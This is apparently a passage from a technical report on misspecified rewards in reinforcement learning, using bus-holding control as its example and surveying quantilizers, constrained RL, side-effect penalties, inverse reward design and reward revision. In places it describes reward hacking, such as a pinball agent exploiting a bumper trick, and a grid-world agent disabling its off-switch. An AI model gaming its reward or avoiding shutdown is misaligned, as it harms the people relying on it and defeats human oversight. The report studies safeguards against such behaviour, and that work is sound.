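| Choose from the top half | 60 | 17 | −3 |
| Always take the highest-scoring hold | 120 | 20 | −20 |

The quantilizer gives up a little of the gain with ten people on board but avoids most of the loss with thirty, although copying the supervisors would be even better in that case. These figures are for supervisors who ignore how full the bus is. If supervisors rarely hold full buses, a base distribution that reflects this would carry some of their concern for passengers into the agent's behavior, even though the reward omits it.

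The guarantee holds because a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth can't choose any action more than ten times as often as the supervisors do. If no action has a negative hidden cost, its expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times theirs. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while keeping to the same limit.

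A small cost can still become large when multiplied by 100. If supervisors cause a serious disruption once in 10,000 decisions, the guarantee for the top hundredth allows one in every 100. *Embedded Agency* compares choosing q to turning a knob that seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

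Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. An agent that chooses from the top half at each of ten stops can produce a particular sequence of holds up to 1,024 times as often as the supervisors would, so a harm that results only from that sequence could become much more likely. If the harm instead adds up from stop to stop, and the conditions at each stop are otherwise the same, the expected total is still at most twice what it would be under the supervisors.

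The guarantee also depends on the benefits and losses that the reward leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds if these hidden benefits have an upper limit and the human examples perform adequately on average. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, large ones could cancel out in the human average, and a quantilizer might keep the losses without the benefits, so only copying people has a guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, either copying people or maximising the score has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

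Even where the guarantee holds, quantilizing isn't always worthwhile. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that if all actions score about the same, departing from what people do adds risk for little gain. Quantilizing is more useful when some fairly common actions score much better than the rest.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 380 to 3,835 human examples for each. One was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward penalised this trick, but the agent's reward omitted the penalty. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the faulty reward scored well on it but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers scored higher than those agents on the true reward.

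The quantilizer that used the top hundredth did much better than simply copying people at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal method, because they learn from a limited sample of human play.

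## Combining objectives with weights, constraints and priorities

Caps can limit the harm from a cost nobody has measured. Once the designer can measure the cost, they have to decide how to combine it with the original objective. They can give the cost a fixed penalty weight, set a limit on it, put the objectives in order of priority, or train several agents and choose between them afterwards.

### The Pareto front

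The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The holding rules that Berrebi and colleagues compared in Portland show what it looks like for regularity and riding time. Here the average hold stands in for the extra time on board:

| Rule | Unevenness, (s/H)² | Average hold (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No holding | 42% | 0 |
| Gap ahead and predicted arrival of the next bus | 13% | 98 |
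| Predicted arrival of every following bus | 7% | 160 |
| Gap ahead only | 7% | 255 |

Of these four rules, only the 255-second rule is not on the Pareto front, because the 160-second rule gives equally even headways with less holding. A designer who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose the 255-second rule. The choice among the other three depends on how much extra holding the designer will accept for a more regular service.

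A weighted sum settles that by fixing how many seconds of holding a one-point reduction in unevenness is worth. The first 98 seconds of holding remove 29 percentage points of unevenness, at about 3.4 seconds per point. The next 62 seconds remove six points, at about 10 seconds per point. An operator who would accept five seconds of holding per point should use the 98-second rule. One who would accept two seconds should not hold buses at all, and one who would accept 15 should use the 160-second rule. Each rule on this front is optimal for some weight, because each further gain in regularity takes more holding per point than the last.

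### What a weighted sum can miss

Sometimes no choice of weights selects a particular policy on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for regularity and comfort. All three are on the front. If regularity has a weight of w and comfort has 1 − w, their weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). A rule that requires at least 3 on each objective does select it.

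Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that this happens wherever the front curves inwards. If the balanced policy scored (6, 6) instead, equal weights would choose it.

An agent that alternates between the two extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Ignoring (4, 4) is therefore harmless if only the long-run average matters, but not if every run has to be acceptable. A passenger who misses a train because of today's long hold gets little from tomorrow's quick ride. A weighted sum also gives the agent no reason to alternate. With equal weights, each extreme scores 5, and so does any mixture of the two.

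Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their average total on each. A single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes four natural rules:

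- Compare policies on the most important objective, and use the next one only to break ties.
- Prefer the policy whose lowest score is highest.
- Prefer the policy that reaches more of its thresholds.
- Bring one objective up to a set level, then maximise another.

The best action can depend on what has already happened. An agent with two totals that is trying to make the lower one as high as possible should add to whichever is behind, but a reward based only on the current step is the same whichever total is behind.

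The theorem is about ranking every policy correctly. This is a stricter standard than making one policy the best, which some ordinary reward can do for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

A designer can also avoid the restriction by keeping running totals in the state. At the end of each run, the agent could receive the lower of its two totals as its reward, which is still a single number but not a weighted sum. The balanced policy would then earn 4 and each extreme policy would earn 0.

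### A limit with an adjustable weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one objective while keeping another within a limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. This weight is called a multiplier, written λ. For a limit on riding time, the update is

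new λ = λ + η × (added riding time − limit), or zero if that is negative

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

In the earlier five-stop example, holding a bus for h minutes saves 40h − 10h² passenger-minutes of waiting. With 30 people on board, it adds 30h passenger-minutes of riding. Suppose the limit is 15 passenger-minutes per hold and η is 0.02. The agent's best hold is 2 − 1.5λ minutes, and the first three rounds go like this:

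| Round | λ | Hold (minutes) | Added riding | Excess over limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.515 | 15.45 | 0.45 | 0.999 |

The multiplier approaches 1 and the hold approaches half a minute. Training is less smooth than this, because the policy and the multiplier change together and the agent has only noisy estimates of the riding time. Large adjustments can also keep the multiplier from settling. If η is 0.05, the multiplier jumps to 2.25 after the first round and the agent stops holding. The multiplier then falls until long holds return, and the cycle repeats.

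The final multiplier also helps the designer check the limit. At a multiplier of 1, relaxing the limit by one passenger-minute of riding would save one passenger-minute of waiting. If the limit were 30 instead of 15, the multiplier would settle at about 0.67, so the last minute of riding would save only 40 seconds of waiting. A designer who values the two equally would see that this limit is too loose. The designer still has to make the trade-off when setting a limit, but can state it in different terms.

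Limits of this kind normally apply to averages, so they don't lead the agent to choose the balanced policy in the earlier example. If the agent maximises regularity while keeping its average comfort score at 3 or more, it does best by using (10, 0) 70% of the time and (0, 10) the other 30%, which averages (7, 3). The multiplier method reaches this mixture as the multiplier oscillates around 1, where both extremes score 10 and the balanced policy scores only 8. To make every run acceptable, the designer has to limit each run, for example with a maximum total hold per trip.

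### Are limits easier to specify than weights?

Roy and colleagues tested this on a video-game character that had to reach a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

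When the marker requirement was the only one, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of those agents also reached the goal well. Adding the lava requirement gave 49 combinations of weights, of which two produced an agent that met both requirements and reached the goal well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and reached the goal well. Suitable weights may have existed between the values tested, but a designer would have had to search for them.

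They then replaced the weights with limits on how often each behaviour occurred. Agents met each of the five limits when it applied alone. When all five applied together, the agent stayed within them but failed to reach the goal. It had settled into a harmless routine that it couldn't improve without temporarily breaking a limit.

Roy and colleagues solved the problem with two changes. They added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, and let the multiplier for that requirement also strengthen the main reward. They also scaled the multipliers so that their sum could never exceed 1. Without this scaling, the multiplier for a limit the agent can't meet keeps growing. In one test, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The unscaled multiplier grew until learning collapsed, and performance didn't recover after they replaced the limit with a feasible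 one.

These results favor setting limits over a plain search for weights, although the comparison isn't entirely even. Each agent in the weight searches trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five limits trained for 10 million and needed the extra techniques. The tests also measured how well agents met limits the researchers had chosen, not whether designers choose good ones.

A limit is easiest to choose when its units mean something to the person setting it. "No more than one stop in ten should have a hold of over 30 seconds" is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.2. But a limit on frequency treats a 31-second hold and a ten-minute hold alike, so the designer also needs to set a maximum hold length. For other measures, designers may not know what is achievable. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find a sensible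 range.

Designers can also apply a limit after training, as a condition for accepting a controller. Zhang and colleagues would accept the one-minute holding rule only if it lowered passengers' weighted time without reducing the share of completed journeys by more than 0.3 percentage points.

### Targets for the parts of a language-model reward

Language-model rewards often combine several scores, each covering one quality of an answer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score in the reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged overall quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and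 variety, instead of using human ratings.

Training the model on either score alone raised quality at first, then lowered it as the score kept improving. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values for them together differed from the values at which each score stopped being useful on its own.

Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing both scores to these target values. Its multipliers can turn negative, so the model loses reward for overshooting a target. A version that treated the targets as minimums did slightly worse, possibly because one score kept rising past its target. Both versions beat a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose its weights, the same number they used to find the targets. The method with exact targets also held up better than fixed weights when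 training lasted three times as long.

A version that maximised the weighted scores while keeping each below a ceiling performed worse than the other two, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but reduced the final quality, while setting them 10% too high pushed the scores past the point where they were useful.

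A target can protect a quality that none of the scores covers, because the agent stops raising the scores before that quality suffers. But someone has to measure true quality at least occasionally to know where to set the target. On a bus line, the operator could check total travel time at several levels of regularity and set the target where travel time is lowest. An operator that can do this could often add travel time to the reward instead, unless the measurements arrive too late for the agent to learn from.

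Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by adjusting the targets during a single run and occasionally measuring quality. They warn that the range of workable targets in their task was small, which made good ones easier to find. They note that the standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over training converges, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the final policy's convergence for language models with one main objective and minimum levels for the others.

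### Priorities with some slack

A designer can rank objectives instead of weighting them, and set how much of the first the agent may give up to improve the next. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) calls this allowance slack. The agent first finds the best result it can achieve on its main task. It then chooses the policy with the least harmful side effects among those within the slack of that result.

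In Portland, when regularity had first priority, the lowest achievable unevenness was 7%. With no slack, the 160-second and 255-second rules tie, so the agent takes the one with less holding. A slack of six percentage points lets it use the 98-second rule, and a slack of 35 points lets it stop holding altogether.

The last case shows that the agent will use as much slack as it needs to reduce the second objective, however small the reduction. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer paper by the researchers, discusses this weakness. An operator who allowed 35 points as a generous upper limit might have preferred the 98-second rule, but the agent has no reason to stop there.

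In a task with many steps, the agent spreads the total slack, δ, across its decisions. At each step, it may take any action whose expected total reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best available, where γ is the factor by which it discounts rewards for each step of delay. If γ is 0.95 and the total slack is 10, each action may fall short by up to 0.5, because losing 0.5 at every step adds up to 10 after discounting.

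If the agent knows which actions cause harm, it can also calculate the smallest slack that avoids all harm. It solves the task once with every action available and again with the harmful ones forbidden, and the difference in total penalty is the slack it needs. In one of the tests, a simulated car receives a penalty of 1 for crossing a square quickly and 2 for crossing it slowly, and it splashes water if it drives through a puddle quickly. Suppose its route has 20 squares, three of them with puddles. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty is 20 at full speed and 23 if the car slows for each puddle, so the slack has to be 3. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no amount of slack is enough, and the user has to decide how much to sacrifice to reduce the harm.

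Ranking objectives by priority works well when they are measured in different units, such as the time to push a box across a room and the cost of cleaning the rug on the way. It also suits side effects that are unwelcome but tolerable, since the main task always comes first. In tests, the agent began without knowing the penalty for side effects and had to learn it from feedback. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extend the approach in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* to harms that arise when several agents act together. They found that coordinated agents caused less harm than uncoordinated ones.

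### Training many policies and choosing later

All these methods require a decision about the trade-off before training, when the designer knows least about what is possible. Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, then letting people choose one. The operator can then switch policies without retraining when priorities change and, if something goes wrong, see what the other policies would have sacrificed.

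The table of Portland rules is a small version of such a set. An operator can look at it and decide that six points of unevenness aren't worth another minute of holding, without choosing a weight. With more objectives, the set becomes much larger and its options harder to compare. A set trained only by varying the weights still omits the inward-curving parts of the front.

Learning many policies doesn't by itself reveal a forgotten cost. In the scheme that Vamplew and colleagues propose, people review what the chosen policy did and may discover an objective that the system lacks. If they do, they have to change the system itself rather than select another policy.

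### Two lines on one street

Bus lines that share a street add another conflict, because a hold that helps one line can delay the other. Suppose two lines each run every 12 minutes, and many people at the shared stops can take either. If the second line always arrives just behind the first, both have even headways, but people who can take either line wait six minutes on average. Moving the second line to the middle of the gap would cut their wait to three minutes. But holding its buses to do this would delay everyone already on them, and people who need that particular line would gain nothing.

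Wang and Sun (2023), in *Multi-objective multi-agent deep reinforcement learning to reduce bus bunching for multiline services*, treat bus bunching as a problem with several objectives. Their agents receive information about both lines, and a separate part of the system adjusts the objectives' weights during the day based on how well the buses have been running. Yu and colleagues say the two lines cooperate through these changing weights. In tests on real bus lines, adding information about the other line improved control, and adjusting the weights to reduce passengers' waiting made the service more regular still.

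The measure used to choose the weights therefore matters as much as the weights. If it covers only waiting time, riding time is still left out.

*Coordinated dual-objective transit signal priority* considers both regular headways and travel time for a transit line in Toronto, using traffic signals at consecutive intersections instead of holding vehicles. A green light can help a late vehicle catch up, which both improves regularity and shortens the ride. Adding a way to speed vehicles up can therefore make better outcomes possible on both objectives, while changing the weights only selects among the outcomes already available.

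### Is one number enough?

The choice between weights and other rules is part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. They acknowledged that agents often have several objectives, but argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They also preferred one general method to separate methods for special cases.

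Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles several rewards also works with one, but the reverse isn't true. They point out that animals pursue food, water, safety and company through separate signals, whose importance changes with circumstances. Animals have these many objectives even though evolution may have selected only for reproduction. They accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives in the same way, but think it more practical to design them directly.

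Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is more dangerous than a list of separate rewards. *Reward is Enough* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or start a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. Their argument is strongest where the designer knows of an objective and would otherwise combine it with others in a sum. It is weaker for omitted costs, because a list of rewards with no entry for riding time has the same gap as a single reward that leaves it out.

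*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must satisfy for a single reward to express it. Four of the five conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice. The goal must rank every pair of options, and the rankings must not go in circles. If one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option must not reverse the order. And for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

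The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse their order. A designer's preferences might violate this condition if they mind a second long hold more than the first. Recording the earlier hold in the state can often fix the problem.

Limits on averages can break the condition about mixing. Suppose an operator wants to save as much waiting as possible while keeping the average hold within 60 seconds. Rule A holds buses for 60 seconds and saves 50 seconds of waiting. Rule B holds them for 90 seconds and saves 60. The operator must choose A because B exceeds the limit. But suppose each rule runs on only half the days, with no holding on the others. The average holds fall to 30 and 45 seconds, so both rules are allowed, and B is better because it saves an average of 30 seconds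 instead of 25. No single reward can produce both preferences, because if A has a higher average reward than B, it still does when each runs half the time.

A defender of the single reward can conclude from this that the operator's preferences are inconsistent, and that the limit was only a rough way to express a weight. A critic can conclude that the limit is a reasonable goal, perhaps set by law, and that the condition is too strict. The mathematics doesn't show which view is right. Roy and colleagues add that even if a suitable reward exists, it may be too complicated for a person to write.

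### When different riders gain and lose

The two-minute hold from earlier in the report, with ten people on board, helps some riders at the expense of others. Counting all five later stops:

| Riders | Number | Change for each |
|---|---|---|
| On board during the hold | 10 | 2 minutes longer |
| Would have caught the bus anyway | 40 | 2 minutes longer |
| Would have just missed it | 20 | 6 minutes shorter |

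The hold reduces the total by 20 passenger-minutes, so it is the better choice if everyone's minutes count equally. But 50 of the 70 people affected lose time, so a majority would vote against it. Someone most concerned about the longest wait at a stop would favour it, because that wait falls from eight minutes to six.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up gains and losses. Suppose each person's preferences and the group's can be represented by average scores, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's score must then be a weighted sum of the members' scores. Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as an extension of this result to reinforcement learning. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide whether a minute counts the same for a commuter as for a person travelling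 to a hospital appointment.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make these decisions alone, since they usually aren't experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for how an operator uses the system. They want the people responsible to see the available trade-offs and choose among them. For a transit agency, those people could be its managers or an elected board, with riders able to object.

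Averages are not enough to judge the effect of holding buses at a control stop, because they don't show whether the same riders are delayed each day. If different people are on board each day, most riders may gain from holding in the long run. But if the same ten commuters ride through the control stop every morning, they lose two minutes a day, however good the total looks. Limiting the holding in any one journey would protect them in a way that a weight on total riding time does not.

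## Guarding against costs that nobody listed

Weights, limits and priorities work only for costs the designer has named. An audit may uncover a forgotten cost, but it can't guarantee that nothing else is missing. Other safeguards are meant to limit the harm from unlisted costs. They penalize change in general, treat the written reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants, keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, or revise the reward as results come in.

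### Penalizing change

A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way if the reward leaves out vases. Instead of listing every fragile object, the designer can penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this reward at each step:

task reward − penalty weight × deviation from a baseline state

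With a suitable penalty weight, the robot walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

Relative reachability measures deviation from the baseline by which states the agent can still reach. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is there, and it shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase cuts off every state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases cuts off many more. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

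Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds:

- The starting state. In one task, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another task, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without them.
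- The state that would result if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. This baseline avoided both problems, and combined with relative reachability it gave near-optimal results in all three test tasks.

The choice of baseline also matters on a bus line. If the baseline is the start of the day, every passenger who has gone home counts as a change. If it is a day on which no buses were held, an agent that has separated two bunched buses keeps being penalized for the gap between them, and can reduce the penalty by letting them bunch again. With the third baseline, the agent is penalized only once for each hold.

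A penalty on every change in arrival time, compared with not holding, would still discourage useful holds. In the earlier five-stop example with ten people on board, a two-minute hold delays some riders by a total of 100 passenger-minutes and saves others 120. The penalty would count all 220 passenger-minutes, although more than half are savings.

Suppose an agent rewarded only for shorter waits also pays this penalty. The table shows the hold it would choose and the true net gain in passenger-minutes:

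| Penalty weight | Hold with 10 on board (s) | Gain | Hold with 30 on board (s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 120 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 22.5 | 83 | −5.4 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 18.6 | 38 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A light penalty helps even though nobody has listed riding time as a cost. A heavier penalty stops all holding, and no single weight gives the best hold for both buses.

Choosing the weight is harder when the true objective is unknown. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights in each task and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who has forgotten a cost can't run that test. The researchers' exact method also compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small simulations.

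Doing nothing can be a poor baseline too. If a self-driving car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the car gets no penalty for spilling it.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on goals the agent isn't currently pursuing. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and estimate the highest total it could earn on each one if it switched to that goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses this reward:

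R(action) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

R is the main reward and λ is the penalty weight. Qᵢ is the highest total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect after it either takes the action or does nothing for one step. If the Q values for doing nothing add up to 20, and an action changes them by a total of 5, a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.17.

The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, so none of them described the side effects to avoid. They normally used 30 of these rewards, but five were enough.

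The tests used five grid-world tasks. In one, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, and in another it bumped into a person. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with the penalty got the best result in all five tasks, while the ordinary agent did so in two. A simpler version that compared only the next step failed a task in which the agent could disable its off-switch, because most of the benefit of staying switched on came later and the one-step penalty was therefore too small.

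The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue more goals than one that accepts it, so its ability increases.

In these tasks, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 but also ends the agent's ability to pursue anything else, which incurs a penalty equal to the weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

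The method may be less suited to bus holding. A two-minute delay makes passengers arrive later but may barely affect what the agent can achieve afterward. The method would penalize the delay substantially only if some auxiliary rewards depended on when passengers arrived.

### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as a clue to the true objective. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. The agent uses this assumption to estimate how probable each possible true reward is:

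P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w lists the weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the amount of grass the robot crosses. P(w) is the probability of those weights before the agent sees the written reward. φ lists the average amount of each feature that results from following the written reward in the training environment. The product w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward.

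β measures how reliably the designer chooses good rewards. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) for every reward the designer could have written, using the behaviour each would produce. A possible true reward becomes more probable if the written reward serves it better than the alternatives would have.

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore cancels out, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was before.

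The robot then samples several possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them. On test maps that were 5% lava, it avoided the lava far more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the task harder by giving the robot 50 sensor readings for each square instead of terrain labels. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward used those readings directly, but did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier with no category for lava.

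The method would help a bus agent only if its training environment had not involved holding. Suppose the agent considers two possible objectives equally likely, one counting only waiting and the other counting riding time as well, and the designer could have written a reward for either. In the five-stop example with thirty people on board, they lead to these holds:

| Written reward | Hold (minutes) | Value if only waiting matters | Value if riding matters too |
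|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting only | 2 | 40 | −20 |
| Waiting and riding | 0.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

If the designer wrote the waiting-only reward for an environment without holding, both rewards would produce the same behaviour there. The agent would still consider the two objectives equally likely, and if it planned for the worse one, it would choose the half-minute hold. But if the training environment included holding and β is 0.2, the agent becomes 99% confident that riding time doesn't matter.

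Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. But a headway-only reward is already wrong in the simulator where the bus agent learns to hold.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that would steer clear of a pot of gold as well as lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the uncertainty by asking the designer to choose between reward functions, using questions chosen to reveal as much as possible about the true one. This method substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments. For a bus line, a useful question would compare rewards with and without riding time in a case where they lead to different holds.

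### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A transit agency may not be able to list everything its supervisors care about, but it can record what they do. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this kind of recorded behavior as a base policy and penalize the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under it. They reason that the proxy reward is reliable only in familiar situations.

They prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves over the base policy:

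true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The theorem measures the gain in each reward in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's mix of states and actions departs from the base policy's. Each combination of state and action has a ratio, which is how often the agent visits it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the agent's visits, minus one.

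Suppose supervisors hold buses for more than a minute at 10% of stops, and the agent does so at 20% but otherwise behaves the same way. Then χ² is 0.11. With r at 0.8, the true reward is certain to improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the agent makes long holds at half of all stops, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations for the same guarantee. If the agent does something the supervisors never do, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

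Developers of language models usually penalize changes in the probability of each action instead. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly than χ² when the agent does something the base policy rarely does. If a state is 100 times as common under the agent as under the base policy, it contributes about 4.6 per visit to the KL divergence but 99 to χ².

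Small changes in actions can also add up to a large change in outcomes. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step caused the dangerous drift in blood sugar described earlier.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared both penalties in the simulators described earlier, where training on the proxy alone had gone badly wrong. A second neural network estimated how unusual each state and action was by learning to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty weight tested:

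| Simulator | Base policy | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The χ² penalty on states and actions also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin simulators. In the epidemic simulator, where the proxy omits political cost, it achieved only 11%, and the best variant, a KL penalty on visited states alone, achieved 21%. Staying near the base policy kept the omission from doing much harm, but the proxy still didn't reward the agent for finding policies with a lower political cost.

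For chatbots, each answer counts as a single action, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states. The average score, measured by a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, was 16.94 after training with a χ² penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 9.16 with no penalty. The base model scored 16.37.

Designers can use the theory to decide how strong to make the penalty, but only if they know r, which depends on the true reward. The method also needs an acceptable base policy. If supervisors regularly hold full buses for too long, staying close to their behaviour preserves the mistake.

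### Revising the reward as results come in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete reward can be safe if the agent leaves everything else alone or if people keep updating the reward. In their recommender example, the reward covers revenue and engagement but leaves out diversity and well-being.

If the agent can't change diversity or well-being, any increase in revenue plus engagement is a real gain (Proposition 2). The agent can still raise utility from 16 to 19.48 by using the spare resource. This remedy requires a way to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many such attributes and nobody has a complete list.

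Alternatively, a person can inspect the system at regular intervals and either change the reward or turn the agent off. If the agent can behave in any way that raises the reward, the safest choice is to turn it off immediately (Proposition 3), because it might otherwise destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as needed to raise the rewarded ones. The person rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of resource). Near the current state, any efficient change that increases this reward also increases utility (Theorem 3).

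The person can repeat this, choosing the attributes again each time. Every round improves utility as long as the agent doesn't move too far between inspections (Proposition 4). The guarantee ends when the most sensitive attribute outside the reward matters as much as the least sensitive one inside it.

In the example, the person first rewards revenue and engagement and should stop when all four attributes reach 5, where utility is 20. If the agent overshoots by 0.1 before the next inspection, taking revenue and engagement to 5.1, utility falls by about 0.004. If it overshoots by 2, which is 20 times as far, utility falls by 4, which is about 1,000 times as much. Faster agents therefore need more frequent inspections.

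Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model (Proposition 5). Each time, the person rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent keeps the others fixed:

| Revision | Attributes rewarded | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
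| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

To update the reward, a person still has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including attributes the reward leaves out. Updating therefore suits a cost that people recognise but can't build into one permanent formula. If nobody thinks of passengers' riding time when reviewing a bus controller, reviewing it more often won't help.

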